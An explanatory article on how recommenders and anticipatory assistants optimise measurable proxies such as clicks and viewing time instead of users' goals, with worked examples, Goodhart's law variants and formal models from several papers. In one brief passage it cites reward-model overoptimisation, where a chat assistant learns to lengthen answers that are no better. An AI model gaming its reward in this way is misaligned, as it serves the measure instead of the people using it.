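# Proxy objectives and misread user goals in recommenders and anticipatory assistants

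## How a system that anticipates needs comes to optimise a proxy

A recommender selects or ranks items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders pick the next video on a streaming service, order the posts in a social feed and fill the front page of an online shop. An anticipatory assistant, or proactive assistant, infers what a user needs and offers help or acts before the user asks. It might point out that two of tomorrow's meetings overlap, or draft an email to reschedule one of them.

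Recommenders and anticipatory assistants cannot observe what a user wants, so their designers choose something they can measure, such as clicks, viewing time, accepted suggestions or ratings, and build the system to maximise it. This measure is the proxy, and the user's goals or welfare are the target. People tend to click on what they want, so the proxy and the target often rise together, and a recommender that learns from clicks is usually much more useful than a random list. Problems begin when increasing the proxy no longer serves the user's goals or welfare.

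Grundy, which Elaine Rich built in 1979 and which generally counts as the first recommender, asked its users questions, sorted them into "stereotypes" by their answers and suggested books to match. Later systems have mostly learned from users' behaviour, which is easier to collect because people tap on things all day but fill in a questionnaire once at most.

### Ranking items and starting actions

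Recommenders and anticipatory assistants both predict from past signals, but they use the predictions differently. A recommender has to fill a screen, so some item takes the top slot however poor the candidates are. Only the order of the scores matters, and adding 10 to every score in a feed would change nothing the user sees. An assistant that starts actions can also do nothing, so it needs a rule for when to intervene. If the score of every possible action rose by 10 while the score for doing nothing stayed the same, the assistant would intervene constantly. An offer or action when the user needed none is a false alarm. Such an error can be more serious than a recommender's, because a reader can scroll past a badly ranked post but a message sent by mistake can't be unsent.

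In their workshop proposal *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) describe proactive systems as ones that anticipate needs, take initiative and act without explicit instructions. They object that people often apply the term to reminders and recommenders, which work differently and have different purposes. The objection is fair as a matter of definition, but the distinction is harder to draw in products, because the same assistant may recommend something and act without instructions within a minute.

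A hypothetical morning-briefing assistant goes through a user's mail, calendar and reading history at seven each day and puts five cards on her phone. It is recommending when it chooses and orders the cards, and acting when it buzzes her phone or moves a dentist's appointment to make room for a run. During set-up, she said she wanted to train for a half-marathon in the spring. Since then, she has opened every card about celebrity news and about a third of the cards about training.

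### Assistants of this kind in late 2026

Products close to this example reached ordinary users during 2026. In May, Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) announced Daily Brief, an opt-in morning digest that gathers updates from Gmail and Calendar, orders them by the user's goals and takes a thumbs up or down as correction. It also announced Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background and is designed to ask before it spends money or sends email. By late July, Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) was promising the agent to Pro subscribers in Australia. Meta's chat assistant had by then gained daily briefings and a half-marathon plan that adjusts to the user's schedule, according to The Indian Express's *Meta AI gets smarter*. In September, Meta began rolling out Muse in the United States, a personal agent that makes unprompted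 suggestions and, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), can act on details a person mentioned only once. The same month, OpenAI, which had tried a morning digest named ChatGPT Pulse a year earlier, introduced its "dots" for some paying users. In December, OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promised that they "find ways to help before you ask".

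Some automatic messages from these products carry out a standing request rather than anticipate a need. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks work this way, and free users can keep up to three, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The dots go further. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) described setting one up on her phone and then receiving notifications without typing anything else. She had been sceptical about agents, and the notifications amazed her, though this is one reporter's experience.

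The announcements by Google and Meta describe features and permissions but give no scoring formula, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight any of these products gives a tap relative to a stated goal. The loop below is the usual design of a large recommender, and how closely each assistant follows it is partly inference.

### From signal to retraining

The briefing assistant records which cards the runner opens, how long she reads, what she answers, which cards she dismisses and what she typed at set-up. A model uses these signals to predict how likely she is to respond to each candidate card in each of several ways. In collaborative filtering, the model uses other people's behaviour. If users who opened the same film gossip also opened a story about an actor's divorce, it predicts that she will open that story too. In content-based filtering, the model compares a card's properties, such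 as its topic, with those of cards she opened before. Many systems mix the two methods. A scoring rule then turns the predictions into one number per card, and the system shows her the five highest-scoring cards and logs what she does with them as new signals.

Engineers periodically retrain the model on the longer log, adjusting it to fit the recorded responses better. The retrained model picks the next cards, which produce the next responses. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data it learns from next.

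A month is enough for the loop to affect the data. Suppose the training card has been in fifth place for thirty mornings and the runner opened it on nine of them. The log then contains an open rate of 0.30 for a card at the bottom of the screen. She might have opened it on twenty mornings had it come first, but engineers can't tell from the log because the system never put it there. They can get the missing information by shuffling the order now and then, though on some mornings the runner would get a briefing that the current model rates as worse.

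Retraining corrects only errors in predicting the proxy. If the model predicted that the runner would open 95 of every 100 cards and she opened 60, the next version will predict fewer. But if opening is the wrong thing to predict, nothing in the log counts as an error, and each round of retraining makes the system better at getting cards opened. A stable mismatch is a gap between proxy and goals that neither retraining nor any party's own interest will close.

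Assistants that run on language models can also create a feedback loop through memory, without retraining. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reviewed OpenAI's help pages at the launch in September. When nobody has made a request, a dot may read the sources its user has connected and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages or control a browser. Disconnecting an app stopped new access but left the old notes in place, and users could not view or edit individual memories, only reset the whole dot. With this design, a mistaken note that the runner has lost interest in running could affect every later briefing. Such a mistake is easier to correct in Muse, because Meta lets people tell it to forget specific things. Interactions with Muse can also feed the slower loop of retraining, since people who do not want theirs used to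 train Meta's models have to opt out.

### The score as a weighted sum

A typical scoring rule multiplies each predicted response by a weight and adds up the results. For card *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P("not interested")

Each P is the model's estimated probability that the user will respond to card *i* in that way, and each *w* is a weight the provider chooses. In this example, a click has a weight of 1, a reply 4 and a tap on "not interested" −5. These weights and the probabilities in the table are invented.

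| Card | P(click) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.90 + 0.04 − 0.20 = 0.74 |
| Training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.65 |

The celebrity card carries the larger penalty because the runner sometimes opens a piece of gossip, regrets it and taps "not interested". The training card gets more replies, such as a request to move Tuesday's run to Thursday. The celebrity card still ranks first with these weights.

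If the weight of a reply rises from 4 to 8 and nothing else changes, the celebrity card scores 0.90 + 0.08 − 0.20 = 0.78 and the training card scores 0.30 + 0.80 − 0.05 = 1.05, so the order reverses. The two cards tie when the reply weight is 5. Raising the penalty for a tap on "not interested" above 8 also reverses the order, even with the reply weight back at 4.

The runner and the predictions were the same for both briefings, but the provider changed the value of a reply from four clicks to eight. Doubling all the weights together would have changed nothing, so the provider is really setting how much each response counts relative to the others. The prediction model cannot supply these relative weights, because it estimates how likely a reply is and has no data on what a reply is worth to the runner.

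The second set of weights favours the training card because she happens to answer training cards, which doesn't show that the weights capture her goal. If the assistant keeps getting her plan wrong and she keeps writing back to correct it, her corrections also count as replies and move the faulty card up the screen.

### What the runner wants

Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and session length. It can be high even when a card does the runner no good, and absent when a card gives her exactly what she needed. If the training card reads "rain until nine, dry at noon", she can take that in at a glance and run at lunchtime without tapping anything, and the log will look as if she ignored it.

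A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does. Judging by her taps, the runner's revealed preference is for celebrity news. A stated preference is one a person reports in an instruction, survey or rating, and the runner's is for training. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after thinking it over, and it may differ from both.

The user's stated preference may differ from the one she would hold on reflection, and her tapping may be more than weakness. She might want the training card first and the gossip kept for the evening. Or she might realise that she named the race only because her colleagues had entered, and that ten minutes of celebrity news is the nicest part of her morning, in which case the taps were the better guide. Even her reflective preference does not fully settle what the system should aim for. If she would still choose, after long thought,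 to train on an injured knee, her goals and her welfare conflict, and a designer who promises to serve "the user" has to decide which of them that means.

Some users say little about what they want. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, noted in late October that Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch, but that most people had no idea what to do with assistants of this kind. This is a commentator's impression, not a survey result. Where it is accurate, the assistant has little besides users' behaviour to go on.

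Ratings help only partly. A thumbs up in Daily Brief is a stated preference about one response, and a user may give it to an amusing card that brings them no closer to a race. A high score on a usability questionnaire can also be a proxy. Zargham and colleagues point out that the standard questionnaires have been validated only for systems that wait for a request, and that evaluations often omit whether an unsolicited action was well timed or fitted the user's goals.

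### Three routes to the same bad briefing

Suppose that by March the runner has read a lot about divorces and has not trained since January. Any of three faults could produce what she sees on her screen, and each needs a different fix.

The proxy may be wrong even when the model predicts it accurately. The model correctly predicts which cards the user will open, and the score rises when she opens them. A more accurate model would not help her and might well make things worse. The provider has to change what the score measures, for example by counting completed training sessions, though that is also an imperfect proxy.

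Alternatively, the designers may have built the assistant to serve her goals, but it misreads them, meaning that it infers the wrong goal from her behaviour or words. She skipped three weeks of training cards because she had flu, and the assistant marked the race as abandoned. Real products risk this error whenever they act on thin evidence. For example, Meta advertises that Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, which is useful only if the person saved the video to cook the dish and not to laugh at it with a friend. Changing the weights on clicks and replies would not correct a misreading, but gathering more evidence or asking the user what she wants might.

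The remaining possibility is that the provider's goal differs from the user's. Its designers could know that she would rather be running and still put the gossip first, because opened cards or purchases bring in money. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems, and it plans to fund the product by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Such a plan gives a provider a motive to prefer cards that lead her to buy running shoes over cards that get her to go for a run, but it is not evidence that Muse's suggestions favour purchases.

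We can tell the cases apart by imagining that the assistant has a complete and correct account of what the runner wants. This would remove a misreading but not a wrong proxy, because a score made of clicks and replies can't include that information. If the provider wants something else, it could have both the account and a score that uses it, and still choose not to use that score.

Real systems may well combine the faults, since a provider that earns money from opens has little reason to pay for a better proxy or to find out about the flu. An auditor with access only to the log would struggle to tell the faults apart, because each produces the same entry for that morning, showing that the celebrity card was in first position and was opened at 7:02.

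## When optimising a proxy harms the target

A wrong proxy may do little damage until engineers spend months finding ways to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity usually breaks down when policymakers try to use it to control the economy. Goodhart's law is best known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

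Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four possible reasons, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can apply to the same product.

### Why a proxy stops tracking the goal

Suppose a card's score is its real value to the runner plus random error. The top-scoring card is probably a good one, but its error probably also raised its score, so on average it will be worth less than its score. If value and error both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, half of any score is error on average, and a card that scores 4 is worth about 2. This is called regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no inexact measure can avoid it, but it is also the mildest variant, because a card that scores 4 is still worth more on average than one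 that scores 3.

Optimising a proxy does more harm when some scores contain more error than others. A film with two five-star ratings will rank above a film with 200 ratings that average 4.4, though two ratings are little evidence. A common correction treats every film as if it had, say, ten extra ratings at the site's average of 3.5. The first film then scores 3.75 and the second 4.36. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, recommends this kind of Bayesian correction and describes the regressional variant of Goodhart's law as seemingly the easiest to overcome.

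The relation between a proxy and its target can also hold over the ordinary range and break outside it, which is called extremal Goodhart. On a service where people watch for between ten minutes and an hour, those who watch longer may well enjoy themselves more. Engineers who then aim for four hours an evening have no data for that range. Perhaps each extra minute is worth slightly less than the one before, but the curve looks straight over the first hour. Or the viewer may fall asleep while autoplay continues, so that viewing time no longer measures enjoyment. Statistical correction for random error would not catch either problem.

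Causal Goodhart arises from interventions. The runner replies to training cards in weeks when she is training, because she has runs to reschedule. An engineer who notices the correlation might make the assistant end every card with a question. Replies then go up but training doesn't, because the training was causing the replies. Choosing among existing cards by their replies would not have broken the correlation in this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case for chat assistants. Developers often train these assistants to score well with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the assistant will then produce longer answers that are no better.

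Finally, other people may respond to the proxy. A publisher that knows a feed counts clicks can write headlines that leave out the one fact a reader wants, which makes clicks a worse guide to which articles are worth reading. In this adversarial variant, the harm comes from publishers pursuing their own goal, and they have good reason to continue as long as clicks bring them an audience.

### A proxy that leaves something out

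Even a proxy measured without error can do harm if it covers only some of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. The user cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The proxy covers only *J* of them (*J* < *L*) and rises with each one it covers. The attributes draw on shared resources, such as a viewer's attention or the space on a screen, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser starts from the present state and changes the world in small steps, raising the proxy as far as possible.

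Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, the optimiser ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. When they started from a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below where it started whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

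In a smaller example, where the turning point is easy to find, the runner has 10 units of attention a day. She spends *x* on cards she opens and *y* on everything the log doesn't record, such as training and sleep, so *x* + *y* = 10. Her utility is √*x* + √*y*, so more of either helps her, but each extra unit helps less. The assistant's proxy is *x* alone.

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | Utility, √*x* + √*y* |
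|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

From *x* = 2 to *x* = 5, the assistant makes her better off. Each further gain in the proxy harms her, and beyond *x* = 8 she is worse off than before the assistant began. The last unit does the most harm, adding 0.16 through *x* and taking away 1 through *y*. The proxy rises throughout, so a chart of it would show steady progress.

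Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimiser converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If the runner's *y* were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy by trading a little *y* for *x*, so it would not yet have converged.

This alone need not be disastrous, since an attribute's minimum value may be acceptable. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which utility falls below any chosen level. The minimum value of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set. Roughly, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

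To see why these conditions suffice, we can choose any level of utility, however low, and consider only the feasible states at or above it. This set is compact, so some state in it has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, we can slightly reduce an omitted attribute of that state and use what this frees to increase a measured one. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below the chosen level. An optimiser whose proxy score keeps climbing towards its maximum will eventually pass the original state's score, and from then on utility stays below the chosen level.

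Diminishing returns are one way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources the increase uses. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources needed for another unit never fall close to zero.

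In the runner's example, utility stops falling at 3.16 because *y* cannot go below zero. The loss would be unlimited if *y* could go negative, as with sleep debt, and her utility were −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*). With *x* and *y* both at 5, utility would be −0.01. At *x* = 10 and *y* = 0 it would be −1, and at *x* = 15 and *y* = −5 it would be −148. It would keep falling for as long as the assistant could lower *y* further.

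### Neth's objection to the compactness condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that optimisation drives the attributes omitted from the proxy to their minimum values, but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when this does harm. Compactness is too weak in one respect, because it guarantees a loss only if some minimum is low enough, and real minimums may not be.

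Neth's example has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can go below zero, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to *x* of about 4.25 and no beauty. Utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each. The feasible set is compact in both cases, so compactness cannot explain the difference.

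Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we pass Neth's utilities through an S-shaped curve so that they all lie between 0 and 1, the states keep their order from worst to best and the optimiser still ends up in the same corner, but compactness fails. It seems odd for the explanation of a harm to depend on which numbers we assign to the states when their order has not changed.

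Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then cannot reach the best outcome. Actual Balance is stricter. It holds if some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every feasible state that puts that attribute on its floor is worse than the current state. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

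Both conditions hold for the runner at *x* = 2. Her best state has *y* = 5, and with *y* = 0 her utility is at most 3.16, compared with 4.24 today. If she instead started with only 1 unit of each because she was wasting the other 8, her utility would be 2. Even the assistant's worst outcome would then be an improvement, so Actual Balance would fail, although Minimal Balance would still hold.

These conditions assume less about utility. Actual Balance requires only that states can be ordered from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it explains. It stipulates that states with nothing left of some omitted attribute are worse than today's, and the theorem adds that the optimiser will reach such a state. Whether a feed with no diversity would be worse than the present one depends on that feed and its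 users, so no theorem can settle it. Neth also notes that these are long-run results. Without further assumptions about the optimiser's path, they don't establish when things will get worse.

### Popular and niche content

Engagement can also fail as a proxy because it records whether a user chose something but not how much she got out of it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) works out how much users can lose as a result.

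In their model, a service shows a user two items on each visit, and she picks one or leaves. Popular items have the same average utility, *V*, for everyone. Niche items give a small fraction *p* of users an average utility of (1 − *p*)/*p* and everyone else −1. If *p* is 1%, the users who like a niche item get 99 from it on average. Across all users the average is zero, the same as for leaving. On each visit, a random term makes every option slightly better or worse, and the user picks the one that is best for her. Engagement is the share of visits on which she picks an item, and utility is the sum of what she gets from her choices. Both measures give later visits less weight.

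Besbes and colleagues proved that when *p* is small enough, a service maximises engagement by showing everyone two popular items on every visit. With *V* = 1, users then pick something on 84% of visits. Niche lovers would pick something on practically every visit if the service showed them niche items, but that would raise engagement by at most 16 percentage points, and only for very few people. To find them, the service would have to try niche items on everybody else.

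Utility has no such ceiling. The fewer niche lovers there are, the more each of them gains, so their gain averaged over all users stays at about 1 per visit however rare they are. The always-popular policy provides 1.86 per visit, about 35% less than a recommender could provide if it knew everyone's taste from the start.

The alternative policy, called PEAR, first shows each user one popular and one niche item. After each choice it updates the probability that she is a niche lover, and it switches to two popular items once that probability drops below *p*. With *V* = 1, someone who dislikes niche content picks the niche item on 9% of these trial visits, so for most people the trial ends after one visit. The table compares PEAR with the always-popular policy for *V* = 1 and very small *p*. The discount factor is the weight of each visit relative to the one before.

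| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The trial reduces engagement by a tenth if a service counts only the current visit, but one slightly worse visit hardly matters if future visits count almost as much. As the discount factor approaches 1, PEAR's engagement approaches the maximum, and its utility approaches that of a recommender with advance knowledge of everyone's taste. The ratio of its utility to that of the always-popular policy tends to 1 + 1/ln(1 + 2e^*V*). For any *V* of at least 1/3, the gain is at least 1/(*V* + 1), which is 50% when *V* = 1. The gain is smaller when popular items are better, falling to about 27% at *V* = 3.

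These percentages depend heavily on the assumption about niche lovers. If they are one user in a thousand, each gets a value of 999 from a niche item, and the whole average gain goes to them while everyone else gets a slightly worse trial. It's hard to imagine a song being worth hundreds of times as much to anyone as a good popular one.

Besbes and colleagues relaxed the assumption in simulations where the value of niche items followed a smoother curve and the service started with no information about it. A simpler policy showed mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits, then stuck with the type the user had picked more often. It still gained considerable utility for little loss of engagement when the service looked far ahead and few users had a strong taste for niche items. The model leaves out boredom, changing tastes and impulsive choices that users regret. In a feed where people make such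 choices, a trial that learns from what they pick could settle on the wrong type.

### Where the turning point lies

Proxies can still help users despite these results. In the runner's example, the assistant used a proxy that ignored half of what she cared about, yet it helped her as *x* rose from 2 to 5. She started out short of *x*, so a little more of it was worth about twice as much to her as the *y* it displaced. The benefit stopped at *x* = 5, where the two were worth the same to her.

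Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. If the proxy includes the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive, weights them as the user would and wastes no resources, then a small increase in the proxy is guaranteed to increase utility. This guarantee holds only near the current state, and the right proxy changes as the sensitivities change.

Measuring the target also causes some loss. Neth compares this with the loss from using the proxy, which for the runner is at most 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. If the questions and interruptions needed to find out what she really wants would cause her a greater loss than that, even a fully optimised proxy would be better.

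With some kinds of error, there may be no turning point. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They proved that which law applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is enormous (the tail of the gap's distribution).

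*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extended the analysis to gaps that depend on the goal. It models optimisation as keeping only the items whose score exceeds a threshold and then raising the threshold. If value and error follow bell curves and value varies more, the average value of the remaining items keeps rising, even though the score becomes almost useless for telling better ones from worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. For example, if value has a variance of 4, error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the average value grows to about 0.8 times the threshold.

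In an example of the strong law, the error is occasionally huge and tends to be largest where the value is smallest. In one version, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the average value of the items that pass it to about a hundredth.

Viewing time could plausibly behave like this. Someone who falls asleep with autoplay on may log nine hours and get nothing from most of them, so a service that searches its logs for the longest sessions will find many in which the viewer was asleep. Counting at most two hours per session would remove most of this tail of long viewing times. How common such tails are in real systems is an open question, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call for others to study.

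If there is a turning point, the proxy cannot reveal it, because the proxy rises on both sides. Neth suggests optimising until things get worse, then stopping to build a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling, not a full measure of it. But even that can be hard to know, because the harm may appear late or have another cause. If the runner's training drops off in February, the briefing may be the cause, or she may have had flu.

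## What behaviour reveals about what a user wants

In March 2012, YouTube began judging its recommendations by viewing time instead of the number of views they produced. Counting views had rewarded videos that people opened and then abandoned. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* treated viewing time as a measure of happiness as well as use: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Cristos Goodrow of YouTube similarly argued in Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow On Why Views Are A Bad Metric* that because people's time is precious to them, those who spend more of it on YouTube must be getting more value from it.

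### The revealed-preference argument

A service that infers what users want from what they choose assumes that people choose what they want. On that assumption, a viewer who watches another video when she could have done something else must have preferred the video, so more use means more benefit. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "revealed preference" to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938 and describes recommenders that learn from past behaviour as relying on the idea.

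The argument that behaviour shows what a user wants has some force. Watching a video takes time, and the viewer can leave whenever she likes, whereas ticking "very satisfied" on a survey takes almost no effort. Relying on behaviour also spares the provider from deciding what is good for people.

People sometimes choose things they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host means well and sees the same empty bowl in both cases.

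Their paper models this with a provider that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from a conflict between the provider's interests and the user's.

### A model with two selves

The user in the model has a reflective self, which looks ahead, and an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen. She sees one item at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

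- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The user then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this property "moreishness".

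At first, the user wants to be there. She sees one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The average number of wanted items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). Each is worth *v* but takes time worth *W*, so her expected gain from them is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*).

When the reflective self has had enough, she can leave only if the impulsive self lets her. With probability *p*, the last item has hooked her and she watches one more. With probability *p*² she watches at least two more. The average number of unwanted items is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, or *p*/(1 − *p*), and each costs her *W*. Putting the wanted and unwanted items together gives:

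expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows about the impulsive self. If expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose the runner from the earlier examples watches short videos in bed. The sleep she loses to each video is worth 1 (*W* = 1), a video she wants is worth 2 (*v* = 2), and *q* is 0.8. She therefore wants five videos on average, for a net gain of 1 from each.

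| *p* | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | – | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

As *p* rises to 5/6, the provider sees the average session double, while the user's benefit from the app falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, she gives up the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They proved that when only *p* varies, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of zero, because as long as she still gains something, the provider can make the feed slightly more moreish and lengthen her sessions without losing her.

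### Why session data cannot separate better from more compulsive

Suppose the provider changes its feed and the runner's average session grows from five videos to nine. The provider can't tell from this average whether the change helped or hurt her. The new videos may have raised *p* from 0 to 0.8, which cuts her utility from 5 to 1. Or they may have held her real interest for longer, with *p* still at 0 and *q* up from 0.8 to 8/9, which raises her utility to 9.

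Recording the length of every session instead of the average would not always help, because in this model swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. Suppose two feeds both have *v* = 4, but the first has *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, and the second has *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8. Both produce sessions of six videos on average, but the user's utility is 14 with the first and 2 with the second. The value *v* affects only whether she opens the app, not how long her sessions last.

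Content that is more moreish can still be better for the user, because what appeals to an impulse is often enjoyable on reflection too. In the paper's third example, *v* rises with *p*. If *v* = 2 + 0.8*p* in the runner's case, her utility rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5. It then falls to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8 and reaches zero at about *p* = 0.9, where sessions average 13.6 videos.

Moving *p* from 0 to 0.1 makes each of the five videos she wants worth 0.08 more, a total gain of 0.40, and adds only 0.11 of an unwanted video. Moving it from 0.80 to 0.85 brings a total gain of 0.20 but adds 1.67 unwanted videos. Some increase in *p* helps whenever *v* rises by more than *W*(1 − *q*), here 0.2, per unit of *p*. If *v* rose more slowly than that, any moreishness would be a loss.

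Longer use can mean less benefit even when the impulsive self plays no part. Suppose the runner wants to learn a stretching routine. With good short videos, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.8, so she watches five and gains 5. A provider that splits the routine into thinner episodes might lower *v* to 1.3 and raise *q* to 0.9. She then watches ten and gains only 3. Each episode is worth more to her than the time it takes, so her choices reveal that she prefers watching it to stopping. They don't reveal whether she prefers the longer course to the shorter one, because the feed no longer offers the shorter one.

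Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in their model, the best feed for engagement can be strictly worse for the user than the best feed for utility only if it is more moreish or holds her interest for longer with items of lower value. If neither moreishness nor item value can vary much, maximising engagement is nearly harmless. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.05, *v* always lies within 0.05 of 2 and the best feed for the user has sessions of five items, their bound limits her loss to at most about 0.6.

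The number of options on the screen matters too. In an extended version of the model, the user picks her next video from several thumbnails, any of which may tempt the impulsive self. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. A bigger menu also gives the reflective self better options, so the best size for the user balances these two effects. Maximising engagement tends to produce a menu bigger than that, although the paper includes a counterexample in which it produces a smaller one.

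### Evidence from outside the session

A provider could learn more by asking users how much time they want to spend, as well as measuring how long they stay. If the runner says she wants to watch five videos and watches nine, the four extra imply a *p* of 0.8. Minimising the extra videos would be a poor goal, though, because a user who has quit watches none, and in the example where *v* rises with *p*, the runner's best feed includes one unwanted video on average.

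Asking people after each session how satisfied they were could also help, but the answers can be hard to interpret. For example, if *v* = 2 and *p* and *q* are both 0.8, the runner's expected utility is 1 whether she watches three videos or thirty. Because *p* and *q* are equal, she wanted about half the videos in either session, and their value only just outweighs the time she spent on all of them. If *p* were higher than *q*, longer sessions would be worse for her on average.

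If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the feed may have become more compulsive and driven away people who had better uses for their time. Providers can also insert a break, which gives users a chance to reflect and leave. If many leave at that point, they had probably stayed on impulse. Another test is to turn on autoplay and see which videos gain the most viewing time. If celebrity gossip gains much more than science videos, it is probably harder to stop watching. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests observing behaviour over a longer period, to move algorithms from what people want in the moment towards what they think they should do.

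All these methods rely on assumptions about how a design feature affects the two selves, and those assumptions can be wrong. For example, a user may leave at a break because the break annoyed her. The model also assumes that the user doesn't change and that she can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to her.

### Experiments on self-control

The model assumes that people do things online that they would rather not do. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this by letting people limit their own future screen time. Someone whose choices always matched her wishes would gain nothing from a limit, because she could stop without one. In 2020, they studied roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, focusing on six platforms, according to their 2026 policy brief on the research.

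In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, giving participants the option to limit their own social media use reduced it substantially. Another part of the experiment temporarily paid participants to use social media less, and they continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. That estimate depends on the model as well as on the experiment.

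They also found signs that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. The two-selves model assumes that a user quits as soon as the app makes her worse off, but she may not notice that it does. Suppose the runner believes that *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.9. She keeps coming because she expects to gain 1 from each visit, but she actually loses 4 on average (5 − 9 = −4). A loyal user may therefore be worse off than the model allows, at least until she learns from experience.

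### Hurried choices and biased rankings

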